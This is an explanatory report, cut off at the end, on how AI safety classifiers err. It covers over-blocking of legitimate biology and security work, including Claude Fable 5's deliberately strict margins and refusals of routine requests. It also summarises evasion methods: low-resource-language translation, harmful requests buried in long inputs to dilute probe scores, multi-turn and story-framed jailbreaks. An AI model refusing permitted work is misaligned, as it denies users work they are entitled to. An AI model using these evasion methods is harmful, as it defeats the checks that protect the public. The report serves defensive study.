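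Biology requests often don't show what the work is for. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), research on a treatment sometimes requires scientists to produce the dangerous substance that causes the disease, and people with harmful aims know how to make their work look like ordinary research.

Sometimes the text of a request shows whether it is harmful, but only an expert would see it. A request may describe routine research but include technical data that reveal something dangerous, and a small classifier may not be able to interpret the data.

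More training can help with missing knowledge but not with missing facts. Let $p(x)$ be the share of requests with text $x$ that are harmful. A guardrail that sees only the text has to treat all of them alike, so over all traffic

$$\text{lowest possible error rate} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min(p(x),\, 1-p(x))\big]$$

If 10 of 100 identical requests come from attackers, allowing them all lets 10 attackers through, and blocking them all stops 90 legitimate users. No classifier that reads only the text can make fewer than 10 errors.

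### Six guard models on 73 biology problems

*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the biotechnology company LatchBio, describes a 2026 test of six openly available guard models on the 73 problems from the company's own benchmark. LatchBio had already used the benchmark on commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which tended to refuse routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. It then tested guard models on their own to isolate one part of such systems.

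It classed 33 of the problems as red-team, meaning that they carry a biosecurity risk that is often hidden, and 40 as routine research. A guard model should block all the red-team problems and none of the routine ones. LatchBio pasted each problem's data files into the prompt, ran every guard model three times and took the majority verdict. It gave a written biosecurity policy to the two models that accept one, gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral. The other four used their built-in categories.

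The table combines published counts and percentages. WildGuard's detection rate follows from LatchBio's remark that WildGuard tied with Shieldstral's best setting. LatchBio gives no detection rate for Qwen3Guard.

| Guard model | Red-team problems blocked | Routine tasks blocked | Correct, out of 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 43 |
| WildGuard | 33% | 28% | 40 |
| Shieldstral, best threshold | 0% | 0% | 40 |
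| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | 38 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | 37 |
| Qwen3Guard | – | 35% | – |

LatchBio reports an overall score of 58% for Llama Guard 4, which is consistent with these counts. Its reported score of roughly 28% for Nemotron is inconsistent with them, because a model that allows 88% of routine tasks and catches 9% of threats is right about 52% of the time.

A filter that let everything through would be right 55% of the time, and only Llama Guard 4 did better. Its lead is uncertain because, although it blocked red-team problems more often than routine ones, there were so few problems that a difference this large would appear by chance more than 5% of the time.

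Shieldstral gave the routine tasks an average score of 0.072 and the red-team problems 0.005. Its AUC was 0.41, and LatchBio concludes that the model ranks the two groups backwards. With 33 problems in one group and 40 in the other, the AUC's margin of error is about ±0.13, so the model may just be unable to tell the groups apart. In either case, changing the threshold can't make it useful.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

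Every routine task that most guard models blocked mentioned a well-known disease or hazard. Five of the six models blocked a malaria-control project, and four blocked a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the models react to these names because the training data associate the names with danger. The names would then be a shortcut, like the explicit words in the earlier scoring example.

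The categories that the models assigned support this suspicion. Llama Guard 4 applied its one category covering biological weapons 34 times to legitimate research, including work on vaccines, and three times to red-team problems. It usually blocked the red-team problems as "code interpreter abuse", apparently because they contained scripts or data files. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria project as sexual content. When a model blocks a threat because of the files attached, that gives little confidence that it will catch a threat without them.

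In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard mentioned in more than two thirds of the runs that the work could be dual-use, meaning useful for both good and harm. Yet in 84% of the runs on red-team problems, it reasoned its way to a harmless interpretation. One request was described as crop research, and the model accepted that description without analysing the technical details that contradicted it.

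The model identified the malaria project as defensive but still blocked the request. The policy it was given allows defensive work only if the work gives no meaningful help towards dangerous biology, and the model classified a specific design as giving such help. The policy's wording may therefore have partly caused this false alarm.

LatchBio also compared the length of the model's reasoning. On red-team problems, which the model should block, the median was 343 words when it blocked and 141 when it allowed. On routine tasks, which it should allow, the median was 321 words when it blocked and 202 when it allowed. Longer reasoning went with blocking in both groups, so giving the model more time to reason might just make it stricter.

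These results are weak evidence of how often guard models fail in general. The set is small, and LatchBio isn't neutral, because it works in the field whose research the guard models block. Biology also lay outside the training of several models, and of the six, only Llama Guard 4 has categories that explicitly include biological weapons. Some of the errors may come from the unfamiliar format of the pasted data instead of unfamiliar science. WildGuard sometimes responded to the data with endless repetition instead of a verdict, and LatchBio reports no comparison without the data.

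The test also covers only one layer of a safety system. A company could still catch a request at a later stage, for example by checking the reply.

### Harmless prompts about security

LatchBio's 40 routine tasks are too few to estimate a false positive rate precisely. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used 1,472 harmless prompts about security and related subjects to test prompt-injection detectors, a related kind of filter. These detectors don't classify requests by whether they are harmful, but similar prompts are hard to tell apart in both cases because defenders use the same vocabulary as attackers.

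Shire and Kim trained three detectors on about 27,000 prompts: two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and a simple linear classifier that counts words and word pairs. For the harmless test prompts, they chose 872 by topic from public collections of chats and instructions, and compiled another 600 themselves to resemble attacks as closely as possible. The table gives averages over five training runs.

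| Detector | F1 on familiar data | Outside harmless prompts blocked | Purpose-written harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31% | 48% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% |
| Linear classifier | 0.966 | 46% | 33% |

DeBERTa blocked only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the familiar test set but almost a third of those from outside it, an increase that its F1 of 0.988 on the familiar set did not predict. Wrong labels can't explain the increase. One annotator checked 200 of the harmless prompts and confirmed that 197 were harmless, and a second, who could not see the first one's labels, agreed on 199.

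The linear classifier's errors can be traced to particular words, because each word has a known weight. It gives high weights to words such as "disregard", "hidden" and "instructions", which also occur in ordinary discussions of security. For example, it gave a score of 0.85 to a user's request for help writing instructions that would protect a legal research tool from hijacking. Shire and Kim have not shown that the two language models rely on the same words, but both models make similar errors.

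A higher threshold would not solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32% of the harmless security prompts at 0.9 or above and 63% at 0.1 or below, with few in between. Even with the threshold set to block as few harmless prompts from outside the familiar data as possible while keeping F1 on familiar data at 0.95 or above, DeBERTa still blocked 23% of them on average. Recalibrating its scores roughly halved the calibration error but did not change the false alarms.

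These rates come from prompts that Shire and Kim selected to be difficult, so they don't show how many requests a chatbot for the general public would block. They are more relevant to a company whose users write about security all day.

Meta's general guardrails wrongly flagged fewer of the same prompts, at 15% for Prompt Guard 2 and 18% for Llama Guard 3 1B. But both missed more than half of the injections in the main test, so they were less likely to flag prompts in general and not necessarily better at telling injections from harmless prompts.

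### Opposite failures in law and code

Shire and Kim also tested the detectors in four professional fields, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts in each. They report results by field for two of the detectors.

| Field | DistilBERT: attacks missed | DistilBERT: harmless texts blocked | Linear: attacks missed | Linear: harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
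| Finance | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Law | 0.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 25.2% |
| Code | 56.5% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 0.4% |

Both detectors worked well in medicine and finance. In law, they caught nearly every attack but blocked a quarter of the harmless texts. In code, DistilBERT allowed almost all the harmless texts but missed more than half of the attacks. Its F1 over all four fields was 0.89, which doesn't show that a law firm would need fewer false alarms and a software company would need better detection.

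DistilBERT's figures for law and code are rough because they varied widely between training runs. In law, the standard deviation of the false positive rate was almost 20 percentage points. A developer who trained the model once could easily have seen a much better or worse result.

The fields also differ in where their harmless texts come from. The legal texts come from cases at the European Court of Human Rights and the code from a public collection of software, while a language model wrote all the attacks. Long, formal court documents may set off the detectors for reasons that would not apply to a client's short question about a contract. The good results in medicine don't guarantee similar results on other medical texts, because the harmless texts there come from a single collection of medical questions and answers.

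### Extra examples helped only on similar prompts

Shire and Kim tried an obvious fix, which was to train on more harmless prompts that look like attacks. They added 419 and retrained both language models. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the purpose-written prompts but barely changed on the outside prompts, going from 31.4% to 31.0%. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48% to 1.2% on the purpose-written prompts and from 46% to 39% on the outside ones, although the second drop could be due to chance.

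The extra examples resembled the purpose-written test prompts, so the models could learn to classify prompts in that style as harmless without learning what makes a prompt an attack. Anyone who tested the repair only on such prompts would have concluded that it worked almost perfectly. Adding more such examples would probably not have helped, since the false positive rate on outside prompts did not fall steadily as the researchers increased the number of examples from 100 to 419.

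Phrasing explains part of what remained. Before the repair, DeBERTa blocked 59% of the outside prompts with instruction-like wording, such as a request to play a character, and 25% of the others. It also blocked 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of real chatbot conversations, compared with 5% of those from Dolly, a collection of written instructions. The training data contained paraphrased harmless prompts from Dolly and none from LMSYS.

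Harmless examples from real conversations might therefore work better than purpose-written ones, but Shire and Kim have not tested this. A company could collect real examples from its own false alarms, provided someone checks that each request was harmless.

### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

Over-blocking became a subject of public dispute in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Only selected partners could use Mythos 5. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about security or biology, a less capable Claude model answered it, so a false alarm usually meant the user got a weaker answer rather than none.

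Security researchers complained immediately. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a head of research at IBM, as writing that the model rejected anything remotely related to security, even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, said that a request to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. Similar problems occurred before Fable 5. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April about new settings in a version control tool and being told he had violated the usage policy.

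People rarely post about requests that went through, so a few complaints can't establish an error rate. But Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal", and its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

Anthropic later published the categories behind these decisions. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing and exploit development, but allow benign work, such as secure coding and debugging. By these rules, blocking Suiche's request was a classifier error, while blocking a penetration tester is company policy. Both users see the same message, but a more accurate classifier would solve only Suiche's problem.

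Between these groups, Anthropic places low-risk dual-use work, and it knowingly blocks much of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin", meaning that the classifier allows a request only if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

After Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, the US government put export controls on it. Officials reasoned that foreign adversaries could do the same, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

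### When it makes sense to block harmless requests

Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of letting a harmful request through, and $C_{\text{block}}$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_{\text{block}}}{C_{\text{block}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

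If missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the company should block every request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests just above that limit are harmless. So a company can have good reasons to accept many false alarms, and much of the dispute is about how bad each kind of error is.

Anthropic argues that failing to block a harmful biology request could be catastrophic, because Fable 5 could give someone who wanted to make a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere. It therefore launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. The safeguards also stopped more attacks than those on the older Claude Opus 4.8. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4%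 of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, although the tasks were mostly simple.

The researchers argue that, at least in computer security, the model adds less to an attacker's abilities than Anthropic claims. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague replicated the few verifiable security capabilities of Anthropic's models with a much smaller and cheaper one, by building better software around it. Anthropic's own review of the Amazon report supports this in one case, since every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If attackers can get the help elsewhere, $C_{\text{miss}}$ is smaller. $C_{\text{block}}$ also includes the flaws that defenders fail to find and fix when their requests are blocked.

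This argument is strongest for routine security work and weaker for the most difficult flaws, which Anthropic says other widely available models can't find. Anthropic also expects competitors to release models of similar ability within six to twelve months, which would weaken its case for such a wide margin.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the margin by revising the biology classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retraining the classifier. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. The change mainly helps people with health and school questions, because requests for professional research still go to the weaker model.

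Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer security interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1, which was released in September. Part of that drop comes from a policy change that lets the model search for software flaws, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifier has become. It also does not show what share of harmless requests the classifier still blocks.

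A coding benchmark gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards still reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%.

### Adding information about the user

If the text can't separate a tester from a criminal, the company can ask for evidence about the person. A passport, a business registration or a record of earlier security work is harder to fake than a bare claim of permission. For a request with text $x$,

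$$\text{odds of harm after verification} = \text{odds of harm given } x \times \frac{P(\text{verified} \mid \text{harmful},\, x)}{P(\text{verified} \mid \text{harmless},\, x)}$$

Suppose that 1% of requests to write an exploit are harmful, and that verified users send 30% of the harmless requests but only 0.3% of the harmful ones. The probability of harm is then about 0.01% for a request from a verified user and 1.4% for one from an unverified user. With the 0.1% limit from above, the guardrail would allow a request from a verified user and block the same request from an unverified one.

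The probability that an unverified user is malicious has also risen slightly from 1%, where it stood before the programme existed. Most legitimate users in this example are unverified, and the programme does not help them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now run such programmes. Axios reports that OpenAI vets security researchers and gives those it approves a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. As of October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels of access.

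| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | None |

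Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences, also in partnership with the US government, which began with a small first group.

Some users wait only briefly for approval. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. But a team that needs Red Team access while responding to an attack can't wait two weeks. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work after approval.

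The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that an outside firm, Persona, holds both, and that contracts limit what its partners may do with the data. Techzine notes that such checks can produce facial templates, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Participants must generally also let Anthropic retain data about their use so that it can look for misuse, because a verified user can still do harm or lose control of an account. But a security firm's clients may not want details of their weaknesses stored elsewhere. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations whose agreements ruled out data retention, but the current programme makes some exceptions.

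Access rules mainly exclude people who work alone or for small firms. Independent researchers can get only the lowest level of access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Access through other companies' products can be even more limited. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, one user was told that only enterprise teams could take part. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, which left out defenders in most of the world.

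Axios also sees power shifting to AI companies, because they now help decide which security firms can use the best tools, and they earn money from the access they grant.

A provider can restrict what users receive instead of vetting all of them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a security alert or a suggested patch. The user never writes a prompt for the model, so a guardrail has no user request to misclassify. A patch can still reveal where a flaw is, but it is much less useful to an attacker than a working exploit. These products suit tasks that their makers can define in advance, so they don't help a penetration tester who has to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

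## Other languages, long inputs and multi-turn conversations

In biology and computer security, a guardrail may have to label nearly identical texts differently. A guardrail may also have to recognize the same harmful request in very different forms. A user can write the request in Thai, hide it in a million tokens of code, or spread it over a conversation. These are mostly input shifts, because the correct label stays the same, although a new language can bring new rules.

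### The same requests in other languages

Most training examples for guard models are in English. A guard model can still judge a Thai request if its underlying language model represents the Thai and English versions similarly, because what it learned in English then applies to Thai. This works less well for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts an early warning from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), who translated harmful English prompts into such languages and found that the share getting past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

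*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on guardrails by testing 20 guard models and general models on 600 English prompts and their translations into seven Southeast Asian languages. The prompts came from three English test sets, and bilingual annotators corrected the machine translations. The benchmark scored the models by AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold.

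Scores on these prompts fell by 5.7 points on average, and Tamil and Burmese scored lowest. The table gives results for five of the models. The last two columns cover prompts about local culture, which native speakers wrote in both languages.

| Model | General prompts, English | General prompts, Southeast Asian languages | Local prompts, English | Local prompts, Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
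| Llama Guard 3 1B | 90.1 | 81.6 | 91.8 | 86.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 84.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 94.9 | 92.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 |

Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than Llama Guard 3 8B but lost more than twice as much AUPRC on the general prompts. AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these losses mean the models separate harmful from harmless requests less well. A service that keeps its English threshold for every language could lose more, because scores may also shift overall.

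An average over seven languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) gives separate results for six languages on 100 plainly harmful prompts. The published scores are consistent with F1. The set has no harmless prompts, so precision is 1 and the detection rate is F1 / (2 − F1). The table shows these rates in percent.

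| Guard model | English | French | Hindi | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98 | 88 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98 | 94 | 93 | 90 | 90 | 91 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 52 | 48 | 44 | 45 | 43 | 35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83 | 82 | 79 | 87 | 78 | 74 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 97 | 96 | 95 | 95 | 91 | 85 |

The two versions of Llama Guard 3 look equally good in English, but in Bengali the smaller one misses 39% of the harmful prompts and the larger one misses 9%. A company that tested only in English would see no reason to pay for the larger model.

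Results on African languages are worse. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) created safe and unsafe prompts about the same local scenarios in ten African languages. Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1% or less, where random guessing would score about 50%. General language models did better. The models that were best at recognising unsafe requests often had the largest gaps between English and the African languages, probably because a model that does badly in English can't do much worse in other languages. As with Young's published and new prompts, a small gap therefore doesn't prove that a guardrail is good.

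### Missing data, bad translations and local rules

A guardrail can score lower in a new language because it was trained on too few examples in that language, because the test set was poorly translated, or because speakers of the language disagree about what is harmful. More training data in the language should help with the first problem, but it won't fix the test set or settle what the rules should be.

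Translating a request also changes its wording, and rewording can affect a guardrail even within English. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) controls for rewording in a test of guards that judge an AI agent's actions. The researchers kept the action fixed and changed only the language of the user's request, then repeated the test with English paraphrases. They report that rewording does not explain the effect of language.

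Poor translation seems to explain only a small part of the losses. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that translation quality had a modest effect on safety outcomes. Some prompts caused problems even though their translations had a perfect quality rating. One of these, in Bengali, asked for a person's US Social Security number. Some countries have no equivalent to that number, so the danger of the request may not carry over.

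Translation can also distort the labels researchers test against. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), a Qwen guard model agreed with human annotators on every Korean example but on only 70% of the Swahili examples. The annotators read all the replies in Korean translations by GPT-5, so some of the disagreement over Swahili may come from the translations. Each language also had only 50 examples.

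Guardrails can score lower on culturally specific prompts even when the text is in English. In one part of Tasawong and colleagues' test, the prompts request content that encourages people to break local taboos. Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUPRC of 56.7 on the English version of these prompts and 47.4 in the local languages, compared with 93.9 on the general English prompts. Most of the drop from 93.9 to 47.4 is between the two sets of English prompts. However, their scores aren't directly comparable, because AUPRC also tends to fall when harmful examples are rarer, and the researchers counted many "sensitive" prompts in the taboo part as safe.

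The "sensitive" label was introduced because annotators disagreed more about cultural content than about general topics. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, and others did not. A guardrail can't learn the correct answer to such a question from more Thai text, because someone has to decide on a policy first.

In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) take that policy from the law. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions and generated test cases in each document's own language, without machine translation. The tests suit a company that must follow those rules, but they can't show how much a change of language alone weakens a guardrail, because the rules and subjects change too. Human annotators also agreed with only 81.6% of the labels.

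Local content can make a request harder or easier to handle. *TukaBench* (2026) found that prompts set in African contexts exposed more failures in chatbots than direct translations did. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), cultural adaptation made attacks less successful against most of the leading open models but more successful against two. Both papers tested whole models, so the results may not carry over to separate guardrails.

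### What multilingual training gained

The obvious fix is to train on more languages, and developers now advertise guard models that cover anywhere from 17 to 119. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that much of the training data is machine-translated from English. Such data can teach a model another language's vocabulary without teaching it about local slurs, scams or taboos.

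Training a guardrail for specific languages improves its performance in them, at least on tests that resemble the training data. *PGuard* (2026) compares guardrails on PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which the test's creators trained for those languages, had the highest F1 for classifying requests, at 0.869, compared with 0.835 for the best version of PGuard.

Some of the benefit extends to languages outside the training set. *CREST* (2025) trained a small classifier on 13 languages for use in 100. The classifier's average F1 on low-resource languages outside the 13 was close to its average on the 13. Azime and colleagues' adapted guard models performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger.

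Training methods matter as well as data. In the six-language test, a 3B model with ordinary fine-tuning caught 94% of the harmful prompts in English but only 53% in Bengali. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* describes training the model to reason about a request, with a further step to align its behaviour across languages, which raised detection in Bengali to 82%. Nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning, and the alignment step added only one prompt out of 100. The larger Llama Guard 3 8B still caught more in Bengali.

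### How a long text hides a short passage

Length causes a different problem, most easily seen in probes. The main model has separate activations for every token, so a probe gives each token a score, and the developer must combine these scores into one. The simplest way is to average them. For an input of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and learned weights $w$,

$$s_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

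Suppose that a guardrail blocks any input whose average token score is above 0, and that one token in a harmful request scores 20 while every other token in the input scores −1. If the input is 10 tokens long, the average is (20 − 9)/10 = 1.1, so the guardrail blocks it. If the same request is in an input of 10,000 tokens, the average is (20 − 9,999)/10,000, or about −1, so the guardrail lets it through.

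Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, because the highest score is 20 at any length. But each additional harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a probability $q$ of scoring above the threshold, the false positive rate for $n$ harmless tokens is $1-(1-q)^n$. The table uses $q$ = 1 in 100,000.

| Length in tokens | Average, with one token at 20 | Maximum, with one token at 20 | Harmless texts that the maximum blocks |
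|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 20 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 20 | 9.5% |
| 900,000 | −1.0 | 20 | over 99.9% |

Neighbouring tokens aren't independent in real text, so the true increase would be slower. Still, a maximum that works well on short prompts can be useless on long ones.

A compromise is to average the scores over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the harmful token in the example gives 1.1 however long the text is. An accidental score of 5 among harmless tokens gives (5 − 9)/10 = −0.4, so the text is not blocked, as it would be if the guardrail used the highest single-token score.

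### Gemini's probes on inputs of up to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues compared these designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples, none of them very long. To test long inputs, they surrounded requests with code from public repositories, putting the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

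Their attention probes replace the plain average with a weighted one, in which the probe learns which tokens deserve more weight. The design they chose for further tests combines this with ten-token windows. If $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight, then

$$s_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

The table gives error rates in percent.

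| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| MultiMax probe, maximum | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
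| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 |

The results closely match the invented example. The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack. The two designs based on a maximum caught nearly all of them but blocked many more harmless inputs. The rolling attention probe kept both error rates low.

Learned weights alone did not prevent dilution, because the combined weight of the unimportant tokens grows with the length of the text. If an attention probe gives a harmful token 400 times the weight of any other, that token has about 98% of the total weight in a text of 10 tokens, 4% in one of 10,000, and 0.04% in one of 900,000.

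Training an attention probe on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations of million-token inputs don't fit in the training chips' memory. The rolling design gave similar results without that expense. General models can have this problem too, since Flash Lite missed more than half of the long attacks.

The rolling probe did much worse when the attacks changed in other ways. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story, the probe missed 42% of those that drew a harmful answer, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The long-input test is also fairly simple. Each attack is one complete request among unrelated code, so the test doesn't cover cases where the evidence of harm is scattered over many files.

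### Harmless messages in a harmful conversation

In a conversation, the harmful aim may not appear in any single message. A message such as "Now do the same for the second one" is unclear without the earlier ones. A filter that reads one message at a time gives each message $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_T$ a separate score $s(m_t)$ and blocks only if some score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If the messages are harmful only in combination, all of them can score below the threshold.

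Weak evidence can also accumulate over a conversation. Suppose one user in 1,000 is an attacker, and an attacker is twice as likely as a legitimate user to send each message in a conversation. Any one message alone then has a 0.2% probability of coming from an attacker. If the messages are independent pieces of evidence, eight of them multiply the odds by $2^8 = 256$, and the probability rises to about 20%. A filter that blocks above 10% would pass every message if it scored them separately, but would stop the conversation at the seventh message if it combined the evidence.

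In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation on 15 closed models. Both authors work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers worry about such attacks. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 1,456 conversations in total across the models, in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on six of the models.

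| Model | Single messages | Conversations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% | +55 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% | +54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% | +9 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% | −26 |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% | −35 |

The models rank differently on the two tests. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest success rate of all 15 models in conversations but one of the higher rates on single messages. Settings also affected the results. Turning on reasoning cut Grok's rate in conversations from 88% to 43%.

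These tests used whole models without the filters that a finished product might add, so they don't measure any guardrail's error rate. The comparison is also loose because each model was given thousands of prompts but only about 97 conversations. The requests in the two tests therefore can't match one for one, and the fall for the Nova models may partly reflect easier requests. The conversation figures count individual attacks, almost five per conversation, so the share of conversations with at least one success could be higher.

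Conversations also give an attacker more tries. At GPT-5.4's single-message rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 13% of the time. In automated attacks on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues found that an attacker model that learned from its failures did worse than the same number of fresh first attempts would have. Some of the apparent advantage of conversations may therefore come from repeated attempts. A fair comparison would use the same harmful aim and the same number of attempts for single messages and conversations.

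*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) meets the first of these conditions. The researchers put a harmful objective into one query, then had a simulated user pursue the same objective over several messages. All three models they tested gave much more harmful answers in the conversations.

### Guardrails that read the whole conversation

A guardrail needs to see the earlier messages in a conversation, but it may not use them well. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests guard models on conversations written by people. Llama Guard 3 1B had an AUC of 0.695, while Qwen3Guard's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 0.997. CRA-Net, a classifier that the researchers trained on synthetic conversations, scored 0.919. Llama Guard can accept several messages as input, so the format alone doesn't explain its low score.

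The AUC of 0.997 may be so high because the harmful and harmless conversations in this test were easy to tell apart. It also doesn't measure how early a guard detects the harm, and detection after the model has given its harmful answer is too late to prevent it.

Attacks are harder to tell apart from harmless conversations about sensitive subjects. Kramár and colleagues built a test in which some conversations about security turn into attacks and others stay legitimate. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of the attacks, about three times its miss rate on short prompts, and blocked 11% of the legitimate conversations. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and blocked 20%. The linear probe that used the highest moving average missed 5% but blocked 75%. The training data included just 41 multi-turn attacks, so more examples might help.

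Other defences look at how a conversation develops. *THRD* (2026) describes one that needs no training. A language model reviews the history for signs such as increasingly sensitive topics, and a separate check looks at the replies, since one partly helpful answer may show where the conversation is heading. Anthropic's exchange classifier also checks replies, reading each one together with the request.

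Rereading the whole conversation after each message takes a lot of computation. Over 20 messages of equal length, a guardrail that does this reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages, compared with 20 if it checks each one separately. Storing earlier computations can reduce this. *Defensive M2S* (2026) proposes training guard models on compressed conversations instead. Compression might also remove misleading surface words, but a guardrail can't recover a detail that the compressed version leaves out.

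## Estimating a guardrail's errors on live traffic

The error rates in the earlier sections come from labelled requests. Live traffic has no labels, so an operator has to find a guardrail's failures before estimating how often it fails. False alarms are fairly easy to find because they are all among the blocked requests. Misses are mixed in with the harmless requests that got through, and there may be only one miss for every 50,000 harmless requests.

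### Auditing a million requests

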